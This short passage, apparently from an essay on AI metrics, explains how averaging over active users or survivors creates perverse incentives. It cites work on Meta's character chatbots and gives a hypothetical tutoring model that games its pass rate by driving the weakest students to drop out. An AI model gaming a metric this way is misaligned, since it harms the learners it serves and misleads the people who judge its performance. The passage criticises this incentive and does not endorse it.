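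The way a company calculates an average can create the same incentive. Nie and colleagues average the amount of use over only the people who used Meta's characters at all, so a version that drove away casual users could raise that figure. Their measure of regularity would fall in that case, because it counts everyone in the test.

A tutoring model rewarded for its pass rate would have a similar incentive. Suppose 60 of 100 enrolled students would pass. If the model discourages the 20 weakest until they drop out, and four of them would have passed, then 56 of the remaining 80 pass. The pass rate rises from 60% to 70%, although nobody has learned more. If the company counts everyone who enrolled, the rate falls to 56% instead.
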